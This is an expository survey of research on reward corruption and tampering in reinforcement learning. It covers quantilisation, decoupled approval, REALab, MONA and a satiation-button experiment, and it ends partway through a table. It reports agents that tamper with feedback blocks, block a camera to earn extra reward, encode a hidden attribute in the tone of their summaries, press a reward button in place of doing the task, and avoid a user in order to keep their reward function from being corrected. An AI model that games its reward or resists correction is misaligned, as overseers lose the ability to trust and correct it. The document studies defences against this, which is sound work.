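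Learning from a person's actions is a borderline case. Suppose there are two states, and in state 2 the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay there, although the agent moves to state 1 half the time. The person may want to stay and succeed only half the time. Or the person may want to leave and succeed half the time, while the agent misperceives the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and state 1 provides no evidence about which is right. An agent that thinks corruption is unlikely settles in state 2, and if the second explanation is correct, its regret is as large as possible.

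Whether the majority vote works also depends on how the errors arise. A fault that affects only the agent's current location fits the assumption, because the agent can get an independent report in the next room. If the stories themselves share a bias, the agent gets the same false report everywhere. Without a limit on the number of corrupt states, it cannot distinguish an environment with no corruption from one in which all the reports are false in the same way.

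Even good evidence helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* tests whether agents do, using a game with the same structure as the mirror proof. One of two options earns a point, and a reporter announces the results. After round 4, the reports may reverse, either because the other option now earns the point or because the reporter has begun to lie. The prompt then includes one independently checked result, which is enough to tell the two cases apart because a reporter that starts lying never stops.

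Three language models judged the reporter by answering with a single letter, without written reasoning. They recognised a lying reporter in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. But when the reporter was honest and nothing had changed, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model called it a liar 38 per cent of the time. It made no errors on such cases when the prompt stated what had happened, so it had not simply misunderstood the question. In a separate prompt, the models chose between two new options using the same reporter's announcements. Even when the two Qwen models had correctly identified a reporter that reversed every result, they chose wrongly at least 80 per cent of the time by picking the option it recommended. These are older models, and one that can reason before answering might do better.

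### Choosing at random among good-looking states

The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra reports. It makes the agent pick at random from many high-scoring states, because a single corrupt state can fool an agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward.

In the simple version, the agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The bound on its regret assumes that there are |S| states, none of them known to be safe, and that at most q are corrupt.

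Since good states are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states are worth δ or more. At most q of the states on the list are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The chance of picking a corrupt one is therefore at most q / ((1 − δ)|S|), and every other state on the list is worth at least δ. (Corruption can also keep good states off the list, but this doesn't break the bound.) The agent's expected true reward per step is at least

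*δ × (1 − q / ((1 − δ)|S|)).*

A high δ makes the honest states on the list more valuable, but it also shortens the list, so each corrupt state is a bigger part of it. Write e for 1 − δ and z for q/|S|. The expression becomes (1 − e)(1 − z/e) = 1 + z − e − z/e, which is largest when e = √z. Its value there is 1 − 2√z + z, or (1 − √z)². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so

*regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².*

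With 10 corrupt states in 10,000, √(q/|S|) is about 0.032, and the best threshold is about 0.968. At least 316 states have a reward that high, so the agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of choosing a corrupt one. Its regret is at most about 0.06 per step, whereas the two agents in the previous comparison could have a regret of almost 1 per step under the same assumptions.

Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser seeks out. It would make no difference if those states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this use of randomness to sorting programs that shuffle their input first, so that no particular input can reliably slow them down.

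The agent has to randomise over states, not actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a true reward of almost 1, and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An agent that picks a random action ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the honest one half the time.

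In most real tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. A policy that draws on many states gets a higher probability, since corruption is unlikely to affect all of them. If δ is the threshold and the chosen policies draw on L states between them, regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/L). The bound can be weak, because an agent that spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states supports only a low δ. The method is also impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy, and a problem with 25 states and five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them.

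### What happened on the grid

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had a true reward of 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action and mostly takes the one with the highest estimate, and with a "softmax" version that favours better actions less strictly. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

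| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and had an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilising agents had similar observed rewards but usually earned far more true reward. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

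The theoretical bound does not apply to this grid, where good states are rare. With one goal tile, a fair random choice between it and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45 on average, and the agent earned far less than that at the two stricter thresholds. With two or four goal tiles, the results were close to those of a fair choice.

### Starting from ordinary behaviour

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the worry behind it, which is that an agent maximising only the money it makes on the stock market has no reason to care whether it causes a crash.

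Taylor's version begins with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behaviour, such as a person's. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction f of the distribution, and chooses among those in their original proportions. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if actions can cause hidden harm, measured on a scale that is never negative, the agent's expected harm is at most 1/f times that of ordinary behaviour. For example, if ordinary behaviour tampers with the score once in a million choices and f is 1 per cent, the agent tampers at most once in 10,000 choices on average.

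This version doesn't require the designer to count corrupt states. Quantilising also achieves the highest score of any rule that keeps every action within a given multiple of its ordinary probability, according to a summary of Taylor's results in *when to use quantilization*. But the multiple applies to each choice, so an agent that makes ten choices in a row with f at 10 per cent can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as usual.

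Either version needs a sensible cut-off. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, lists quantilisation among the defences and says its shortcoming is the difficulty of assessing what is "good enough". In the boat race, circling scored about 20 per cent more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues expect that a quantilising agent would have to give up only about 20 per cent of its observed reward to choose from many winning policies. If an agent could set its own score to any value, the gap between corrupt and honest scores might be much larger, and to set the cut-off the designer would have to know how high honest scores can go.

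Related methods now appear in systems that generate several candidate answers and use a scoring model to pick one. With more candidates, the winner is more likely to be one that the scoring model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a point beyond which stronger selection lowers true reward, and proposes balancing the score against staying close to the model's usual output. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. It tests spreading the probability over several high scorers among 75 candidates instead of always taking the top one. The benefit was modest, because no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. This method still gives the highest scorer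 the most weight, unlike drawing with equal probability from all candidates above a cutoff.

### Corruption that stands out as a spike

Another approach, from *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assumes that true reward changes gradually between nearby states, while a corrupt reward differs sharply from the rewards around it. Under this assumption, an agent can find the corrupt states from ordinary reward data.

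Suppose true reward changes by at most 0.1 per step along a corridor, and the agent observes rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 1, 0.5 and 0.4 in five consecutive states. The middle reward differs from each of the others by more than their distance allows, and the other four are consistent with each other. The agent can therefore mark the middle state as corrupt and learn from the rest with any standard method. In two small gridworlds, the detection algorithm found the corrupt states, and the agent learned the best policy.

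The designer needs a measure of distance under which true reward is smooth. On the grid from the 2017 experiments, a goal tile worth 0.9 beside an empty tile worth 0.1 would also look like a spike. A corrupt region can be smooth as well. If the agent edited the program that calculates its score, all five states in the corridor would show 1, and the agent would have no reason to suspect any of them.

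### When the agent can add corrupt states

In the 2017 model, the agent chooses which corrupt states to visit, but the corruption function is fixed, so the agent cannot create new corrupt states. The worst case already includes a maximiser's preference for corrupt states, so the bounds cover an agent that seeks them out, but not one whose actions raise q.

If the agent's actions raised the number of corrupt states from 10 to 2,500 out of 10,000, √(q/|S|) would rise to 0.5 and the bound would rise from 0.06 to 0.75. Even this weaker bound assumes the designer knows about the change and lowers the threshold to 0.5. If the threshold stayed at 0.968, the list might contain 316 honest states and 2,500 corrupt ones, and the agent would have only an 11 per cent chance of picking an honest one.

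A designer could keep q fixed by including the tampering in the description of the state, but the resulting bound, though valid, may be nearly useless. Suppose the agent can edit a file so that every state shows a reward of 1. There are now 20,000 states, since each of the original 10,000 can occur with the file intact or edited. The corruption function is fixed again, but all 10,000 states with an edited file are corrupt, along with the original ten. The bound is then about 0.91.

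The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if nobody can restore the file. The simple quantilising agent begins by visiting every state, so its exploration would include editing the file. The agent must also know its true state, and an agent that has covered its own camera may not.

Decoupled feedback fails in a similar way if every report passes through one file, because a single edit then corrupts all the reports, as with the thermometers. A safe state still helps if its reports come from a source that the agent cannot alter through any action in any state.

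### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues list corruption that changes over time and responds to the agent's actions as an open question. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) took a first step by modelling agents whose actions can change their own policy or reward function. Their 2019 paper on reward tampering, which replaced that report, looks for designs in which the agent gains nothing by causing corruption and does not try to bound it.

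One such design protects the reward function. At each step, the agent predicts the outcomes of different plans and scores them all with its current reward function. Suppose the thermostat could change its target from 20 degrees to 15 while the room is at 15. An agent that maximises future observed reward would make the change, because the reading would then match the target. An agent that scores outcomes with its current target counts the unheated room as a loss of 5 points. Heating loses only 2 points, so the agent heats the room.

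The current reward function may be wrong. In a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a function that mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user corrects the function if the agent passes by. An agent that anticipates how a new reward function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. It protects its function from correction as well as from tampering. An agent that plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user or to seek out the tiles that alter the function. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

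The proof that this second agent has no incentive to tamper assumes that the stored reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the stored function. The first assumption could fail if other agents can read the function, since the agent might then change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

In another design, the agent treats the true reward as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But the designer must specify how feedback relates to true reward, including feedback that the agent has tampered with. The agent cannot learn this relationship from the same feedback, as the No Free Lunch theorem showed. A variant avoids this problem by using the reward function the user would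 have provided if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent must then learn what produces the user's updates and predict them in a situation that never occurred.

Protecting the reward function does not stop an agent from falsifying its inputs. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its sensors. A thermostat that accounts for the lamp warming its sensor could read 20 degrees and still estimate that the room is at 15, so turning on the lamp would not increase its reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

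These results hold however capable the agent is. Everitt and colleagues prefer them to isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most barriers. But the results concern what an agent stands to gain, so they don't quantify the corruption it might cause by accident or while its predictions are still poor.

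## Decoupled approval: scoring an action the agent did not take

The guarantees so far limit the size, number or location of errors. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, instead allow tampering to change a score by any amount, as long as it would have changed the score of every other action by the same amount.

An equal error in every action's score does no harm, but an ordinary learner gets a score only for the action it takes, so tampering raises only the tampering action's score. Decoupled approval fixes this by having the agent take one action and ask for a score on another.

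### A decision process with queries

The mathematical setting is the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, which Kumar and colleagues introduced. It has states, actions and a true reward, which is used only to evaluate the agent. At each step, the agent sends a query to a supervisor and learns from the answer.

Suppose the agent is in state x. It takes an action u, which moves the world to a new state x′, and it also sends a query. The supervisor's answer, the true feedback, depends on x and the query. The agent receives

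*observed feedback = c(x′, query, true feedback),*

where c is the corruption function. Since x′ depends on u, the agent's actions affect the errors in its feedback. A query can ask about an action or request a demonstration. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is always the action the agent is taking and the answer is its reward.

Uesato and colleagues use approval feedback. The query is an action v, and the answer f(x, v) is a number for how much the supervisor wants the agent to take v in state x. Unlike a reward, approval takes later consequences into account. A thermostat gets a poor reward for the first few minutes of heating a cold room, but a supervisor who knows that the room will warm up can approve of heating from the start. The agent therefore doesn't need to plan ahead, and learns to take the action with the highest approval in each state. The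 theory assumes that the supervisor knows the world well enough for these actions to produce the highest total true reward.

No method can cope with every corruption function, as the No Free Lunch theorem showed. Uesato and colleagues assume that the corruption is additive and doesn't depend on the query:

*observed approval = f(x, v) + c(x′).*

The offset c(x′) can be any number and can differ between states, but within a state it is the same for every query. For example, the agent might be able to press a button that adds points to its score.

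### The algorithm and why the offset cancels

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy so that actions with high scores become more likely. Write π(v|x) for the probability that the policy picks v in state x. The decoupled version repeats these steps:

1. Observe the state x.
2. Draw an action u from the policy, and independently draw a query v from the same policy.
3. Take action u, which moves the world to x′.
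4. Receive the score f(x, v) + c(x′).
5. Add α × score × ∇log π(v|x) to θ.

Here α is a small step size, and ∇log π(v|x) is the direction of change in θ that raises the log-probability of v fastest. A high score therefore makes the query v more likely. The update does not treat the score as feedback on u, the action the agent took. If step 2 set v equal to u, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method.

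The proof averages the update over all the random draws. Leaving out α, the expected update is

*E[f(x, v) ∇log π(v|x)] + E[c(x′) ∇log π(v|x)].*

The first term is the update the agent would get from honest approval. In the second term, x′ depends on u and not on v. The two draws are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

*E[c(x′)] × E[∇log π(v|x)].*

The last factor is zero. Since ∇log π equals ∇π/π, its average over the policy is the sum of ∇π(v|x) over all actions v, which equals the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0. The expected update is therefore the same as with honest approval, however large the offset.

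The ordinary method lacks this protection because the action that causes the offset also gets the credit. The average of the product therefore doesn't split into a product of averages.

The supervisor could achieve something similar by scoring each proposed action before the agent takes it, because an action cannot corrupt a score that has already arrived. But the agent would then have to wait for the supervisor at every step, whereas decoupling lets the supervisor answer later.

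### Work and tampering

Suppose work has an approval of 1. Tampering has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the score the agent receives, whichever action the query was about.

| Action taken | Action queried | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 |

An ordinary learner encounters only the first and last rows, so it compares 1 with 10 and learns to tamper. A decoupled learner encounters all four. If it takes each action half the time, queries about work average 6 and queries about tampering average 5. If it tampers nine times out of ten, the averages are 10 and 9. In both cases work scores 1 higher, which is the true difference.

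The offset makes learning noisier. For a policy whose single parameter is the log-odds of working, with both actions equally likely, the average update is 0.25 with or without the offset, but the offset raises the standard deviation from 0.25 to about 3.7. The learner needs about 220 times as many samples to estimate the average update equally well. An offset of 100 would raise the standard deviation to about 36. The theorem sets no limit on the offset, but a large enough one would make learning impractically slow.

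Uesato and colleagues ran this example 100 times from random starting points. The decoupled learner preferred work more than 80 per cent of the time in 95 runs, and the ordinary approval learner did so in none. They also generated 1,000 small environments at random, each with ten states and four actions. The decoupled learner earned more than 80 per cent of its supervisor's return in all of them, and the ordinary approval learner did so in 35 per cent.

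### Independent draws can still be correlated

Even when the query is drawn separately, a decoupled version of Q-learning can learn to tamper, because the policy changes while the agent is building up its estimates.

Suppose the agent tampers 90 per cent of the time in one phase of training and 10 per cent in another phase of the same length, and asks about tampering in the same proportions. The average offset is 9 in the first phase and 1 in the second. Within each phase, work scores 1 higher than tampering on average. But 90 per cent of the queries about tampering come from the first phase, when scores are high, so they average 8.2 overall. Most queries about work come from the second phase, and they average 2.8. Tampering looks much better overall, although it never raised the score of one query more than another.

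The correction divides the size of each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then count for more, and both phases contribute equally to both averages, which become 6 and 5 again. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the estimated differences in approval between actions converge to the true differences. In the work example, the corrected version preferred work more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 for the uncorrected version.

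### A score stored in movable blocks

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper with their feedback when they can. The feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry.

One block is the base, and the other marks the value. At each step the simulator places the marker relative to the base's original position, but the reading depends on the base's current position. If the agent moves the marker, only the next reading is wrong, but if it moves the base three units, every later reading is wrong by three.

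In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The table gives the main results from Uesato and colleagues.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
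| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row learned from true rewards and gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than that. Using a trained detector to penalise tampering did not help the standard agent.

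Decoupling accounts for the fall from 18 to 6 per cent. The larger fall, from 78 to 18 per cent, came from replacing rewards with approval. An approval agent does not plan ahead, so it moved the blocks only when its route to the apples took it close to them. It also had better information than the standard agent, because the simulated supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards. The comparison doesn't show how much of the larger fall was due to the agent not planning ahead and how much to this better information.

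An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point. This measure includes accidents and misses smaller changes. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working, and they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

The results average two training runs per agent, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 per cent between runs, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 per cent across three runs. The gap between 18 and 6 per cent is larger than the variation between runs, but two runs per agent is a small sample.

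The supervisor in this task ignored tampering, but in a second task Uesato and colleagues trained the supervisor to disapprove of tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 per cent of episodes, while all the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 per cent, with or without decoupling. The extra query may therefore add little when tampering is easy to recognise.

### When tampering favours one answer

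The additive assumption is strong, and Uesato and colleagues expect it to fail in many real settings. REALab doesn't strictly satisfy it either, so the experiments there test the method outside the theorem's conditions.

The assumption holds if the personal assistant, which learns from its user's ratings, puts the user in a good mood and so raises every rating by a point. It fails if the assistant gets the user addicted to games, because approval then rises only for suggesting games. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the score specifically for queries about itself, for example by persuading a person to favour one particular answer.

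Suppose, in the work example, that tampering adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering, and that the agent tampers with probability p. Queries about work now have an average score of 1, and queries about tampering have an average of 10p. Work scores higher only when p is below 0.1, so the expected update makes tampering rarer below that threshold and more common above it. With a bonus of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.001. The outcome therefore depends again on the size of the corruption, and also on how often the agent tampers at the start of training.

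Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to future work. The threshold in this example also assumes that the effect lasts only one step. If the user's new taste for games persists, later queries about games get the bonus whatever action the agent takes at the time, so drawing the query separately gives no protection.

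The form of the feedback matters too. Some REALab agents learned by imitating demonstrations. The blocks stored the demonstrator's action as a whole number, so an offset of 1 turned it into a different action. Imitation agents that learned through the blocks earned about half or a quarter as much as those with secure feedback, depending on the method.

### A supervisor who can see ahead

Decoupled approval requires a person or model to predict the effect of an action that the agent may never take. A thermometer cannot do this because it only measures the temperature after the controller has acted. If the controller switched on the lamp, the reading does not show how warm the room would have been if the controller had heated it instead.

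Approval is harder to give than an ordinary rating because the supervisor must judge the queried action without seeing what it leads to. If the supervisor wrongly favours a harmful action, decoupling does not help, because the theorem treats the supervisor's answer as the true feedback.

A person would find broad actions, such as sending a robot to a particular place, easier to judge than individual motor commands. But a single broad action can set off a long sequence of smaller ones, which may include tampering. Uesato and colleagues mention using AI systems to help the supervisor.

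The amount of feedback needed is another obstacle. Most of the REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could give feedback on. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval methods that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those experiments did not test tampering.

### Scoring the future with the current reward function

Decoupled approval leaves the agent able to tamper but stops training from favouring tampering. Current-reward-function optimisation, the design in which a thermostat scores its plans with its present target temperature, has a similar aim. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals.

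Let R₁ be the reward function stored at step 1, R₂ the one stored at step 2, and so on. An ordinary agent that plans at step 1 maximises

*R₂(x₂) + R₃(x₃) + …,*

which it can raise by rewriting the later functions. A current-reward agent maximises

*R₁(x₂) + R₁(x₃) + …,*

and its actions come too late to change R₁.

As a result, the agent may undo its own work. If it has been pushing rocks into a goal area and the user changes the reward function to reward only diamonds, it may push the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between an agent that accounts for such changes when planning and one that ignores them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user correct it. The choice may also be a side effect of the training algorithm. Earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA account for the changes, while Q-learning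 may ignore them.

Current-reward optimisation needs a reward function that can score imagined outcomes and an agent that can predict those outcomes. With decoupled approval, the supervisor predicts them instead. Current-reward optimisation also leaves the reward function's inputs unprotected. The proof for decoupled approval covers errors that arise anywhere in the channel, provided that the error is the same for every query.

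### MONA and the blocked camera

*MONA* describes a training method of the same name, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It keeps the far-sighted supervisor and the short-sighted agent but drops the separate query. Each action the agent takes is scored as its immediate reward plus the supervisor's estimate of how useful it will be later. Training does not pass later rewards back to earlier actions.

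The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through a plan that needs at least two steps. If an action's score contains no later rewards, the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would earn reward later. A theorem in *MONA* states this in causal terms. When choosing an action, the agent has an incentive to control the state the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but none of the later states or rewards.

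That leaves tricks that work in one step, such as the lamp, which improves the thermometer's reading straight away. The agent still has a reason to influence the overseer who is about to score it, for example by making a bad action sound promising.

The clearest test is a small world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It observes a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera pointed at the hole ends it early if it detects a box falling in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

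The agent can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then put both boxes in the hole. Ignoring step penalties, this gives an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, so an agent learns to do it only if training gives that step credit for the later reward.

In ten training runs per method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, and agents trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. The rates for MONA were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent.

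*MONA* also reports a test in which training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent switched to the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn it from scratch. MONA therefore doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover that it can block the camera.

The overseer's scores in these runs came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which made hacking more likely. They could often still find a planning distance long enough for the task but too short for the hack. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, the safe planning distance was longer. A designer who doesn't know how complicated the hack is would have to guess that distance cautiously.

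Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned from examples. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

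### Approval must not depend on the outcome

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer bases its approval on actual outcomes. *MONA* tests this with a language model that handles invented loan applications in two steps. The model writes a summary without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances matched it 70 per cent of the time. A model that used nationality could therefore get more reward than one that ignored it.

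With approval based on the summary alone, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The researchers then gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy's decisions came to depend on nationality. Because the approval now came from the result of a real decision, the model again had an incentive to influence that decision.

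An overseer who judges only whether a plan looks sensible avoids this, but the agent then has no incentive to learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. The method doesn't necessarily limit the agent to the overseer's level. If approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, the best short-sighted policy earns at least as much as the expert.

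MONA also does not guarantee that hacking will never occur. An agent might push a box in front of the camera because that was on the way to the hole. Once the camera is blocked, pushing the second box into the hole earns another point immediately, so the agent no longer needs a plan to do it.

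## A reward with a provable ceiling and a button that fills it

MONA and decoupled approval change which actions get credit for a score. A designer could instead leave training as it is and cap the total reward from tampering. If the task earns more than the cap, an agent that maximises observed reward should still do the task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea by giving agents a button that collects a reward with a provable ceiling. With the button available, almost none of the agents learned the task, although doing it would have earned them about twice as much observed reward.

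### Three needs and a drive

The reward is modeled on hunger. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an animal's internal state by quantities such as glucose level and body temperature. It defines "drive" as how far these quantities are from their ideal values, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces drive.

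Metoyer's agents have three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step, such as 1/160. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object empties the need to grasp, and opening a door empties the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squares,

*D = explore² + grasp² + open²,*

which starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At each step the agent receives the fall in D, or loses points if D has risen. Picking up a key at the start, for example, pays about 0.25. This "satiation reward" comes on top of the task reward, which the agent gets only when it finishes the task, and gives a beginner some guidance on the way there.

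The button is an extra action that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is input tampering, because the needs are inputs to the reward function.

### Why no policy can earn more than 0.75

Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. Over an episode of T steps, the satiation rewards add up to

*(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.*

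This is a telescoping sum, in which every term except the first and last cancels. The drive is never negative, so the total is at most D₀, which is 0.75.

The learner in the experiment discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ with γ = 0.99. The terms then no longer cancel exactly, but we can regroup them:

*D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.*

Everything after D₀ is zero or negative, so the ceiling still holds.

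The proof doesn't depend on what changes the needs, so it also applies to the button. An agent that presses it at the first step gets the full 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 more steps and the drive is 0.03. By then the agent has lost 0.03 points, and a second press only restores them. The thermostat's lamp, by contrast, gave a new gain at every step.

### What the best policy does

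The ceiling removes the incentive to abandon the task only if solving the task is worth more than 0.75. Metoyer checked this condition after the experiments. A search program found the shortest solution for 200 layouts of each task, and Metoyer calculated what these solutions would earn, including versions with one or two button presses. On every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, a solution earned more than 0.75. For the button settings in the main task, the best solutions found earned a discounted total of at least 1.462.

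An agent that maximised observed reward would therefore solve the task but also press the button. Metoyer computed the exact best policy for a smaller world with only the needs to grasp and open. With slow growth (1/160), the policy pressed the button once, on the first step, and then went to the goal. With faster growth (1/40), it pressed on the first step and again just before reaching the goal.

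A standard theorem does not rule out these presses, although it seems to at first. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the result that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it is the *discounted* difference of a fixed function of the state. The satiation reward is a plain difference, so an agent that discounts future reward benefits from reducing its drive early. The agent's actions also affect the final drive D_T.

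But the agent gains little by pressing the button early. It empties both needs anyway on its way to the goal, by picking up the key and opening the door, so an early press mostly brings the same relief a few steps sooner. When the needs grow slowly, a penalty of about 0.0114 per press is enough to make the best policy in the small world stop pressing.

### With and without the button

Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The main task, DoorKey, requires an agent on an 8-by-8 grid to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The second task, KeyCorridor, requires it to fetch a ball from behind a locked door. The agent sees only its own needs and a small area in front of it. Each training run lasted 2 million steps, and Metoyer used the same random seeds with and without the button.

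The DoorKey runs covered two growth rates, with and without advantage normalisation. Normalisation rescales the advantages (how much better each action did than usual) in each small batch of experience to a standard spread. The table shows how many of 20 seeds solved the task.

| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without button | Solved with button | Steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
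| 1/160 | on | 20 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | off | 20 | 0 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | on | 11 | 1 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 20 | 0 | 18.9% |

In total, 71 of 80 seeds solved DoorKey without the button and 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, all 20 seeds succeeded without the button and none with it. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 to succeed with the button.

The satiation reward helped as long as the agent could not fill it directly. With normalisation on, 11 of 20 seeds solved DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding the satiation reward (with slow growth) raised this to 20, and adding the button as well cut it to one. In KeyCorridor, all 20 seeds succeeded with the task reward alone. With normalisation off, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey, so that comparison cannot show whether a reward with a button is worse than no extra reward.

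Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the later rounds of training. Of 23 hypotheses, nine were unsupported, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* lists them all. For the last three rounds, Metoyer also recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of each set of predictions, which lets readers check that the text is unchanged, but they have to take Metoyer's word for when it was written. The button's effect is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from two small worlds and one learning algorithm with almost the same settings throughout. One setting that might matter a lot, a bonus that encourages varied actions, was never changed.

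### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a price from the reward at every press, using DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Seeds solved (of 20) | Steps spent pressing | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
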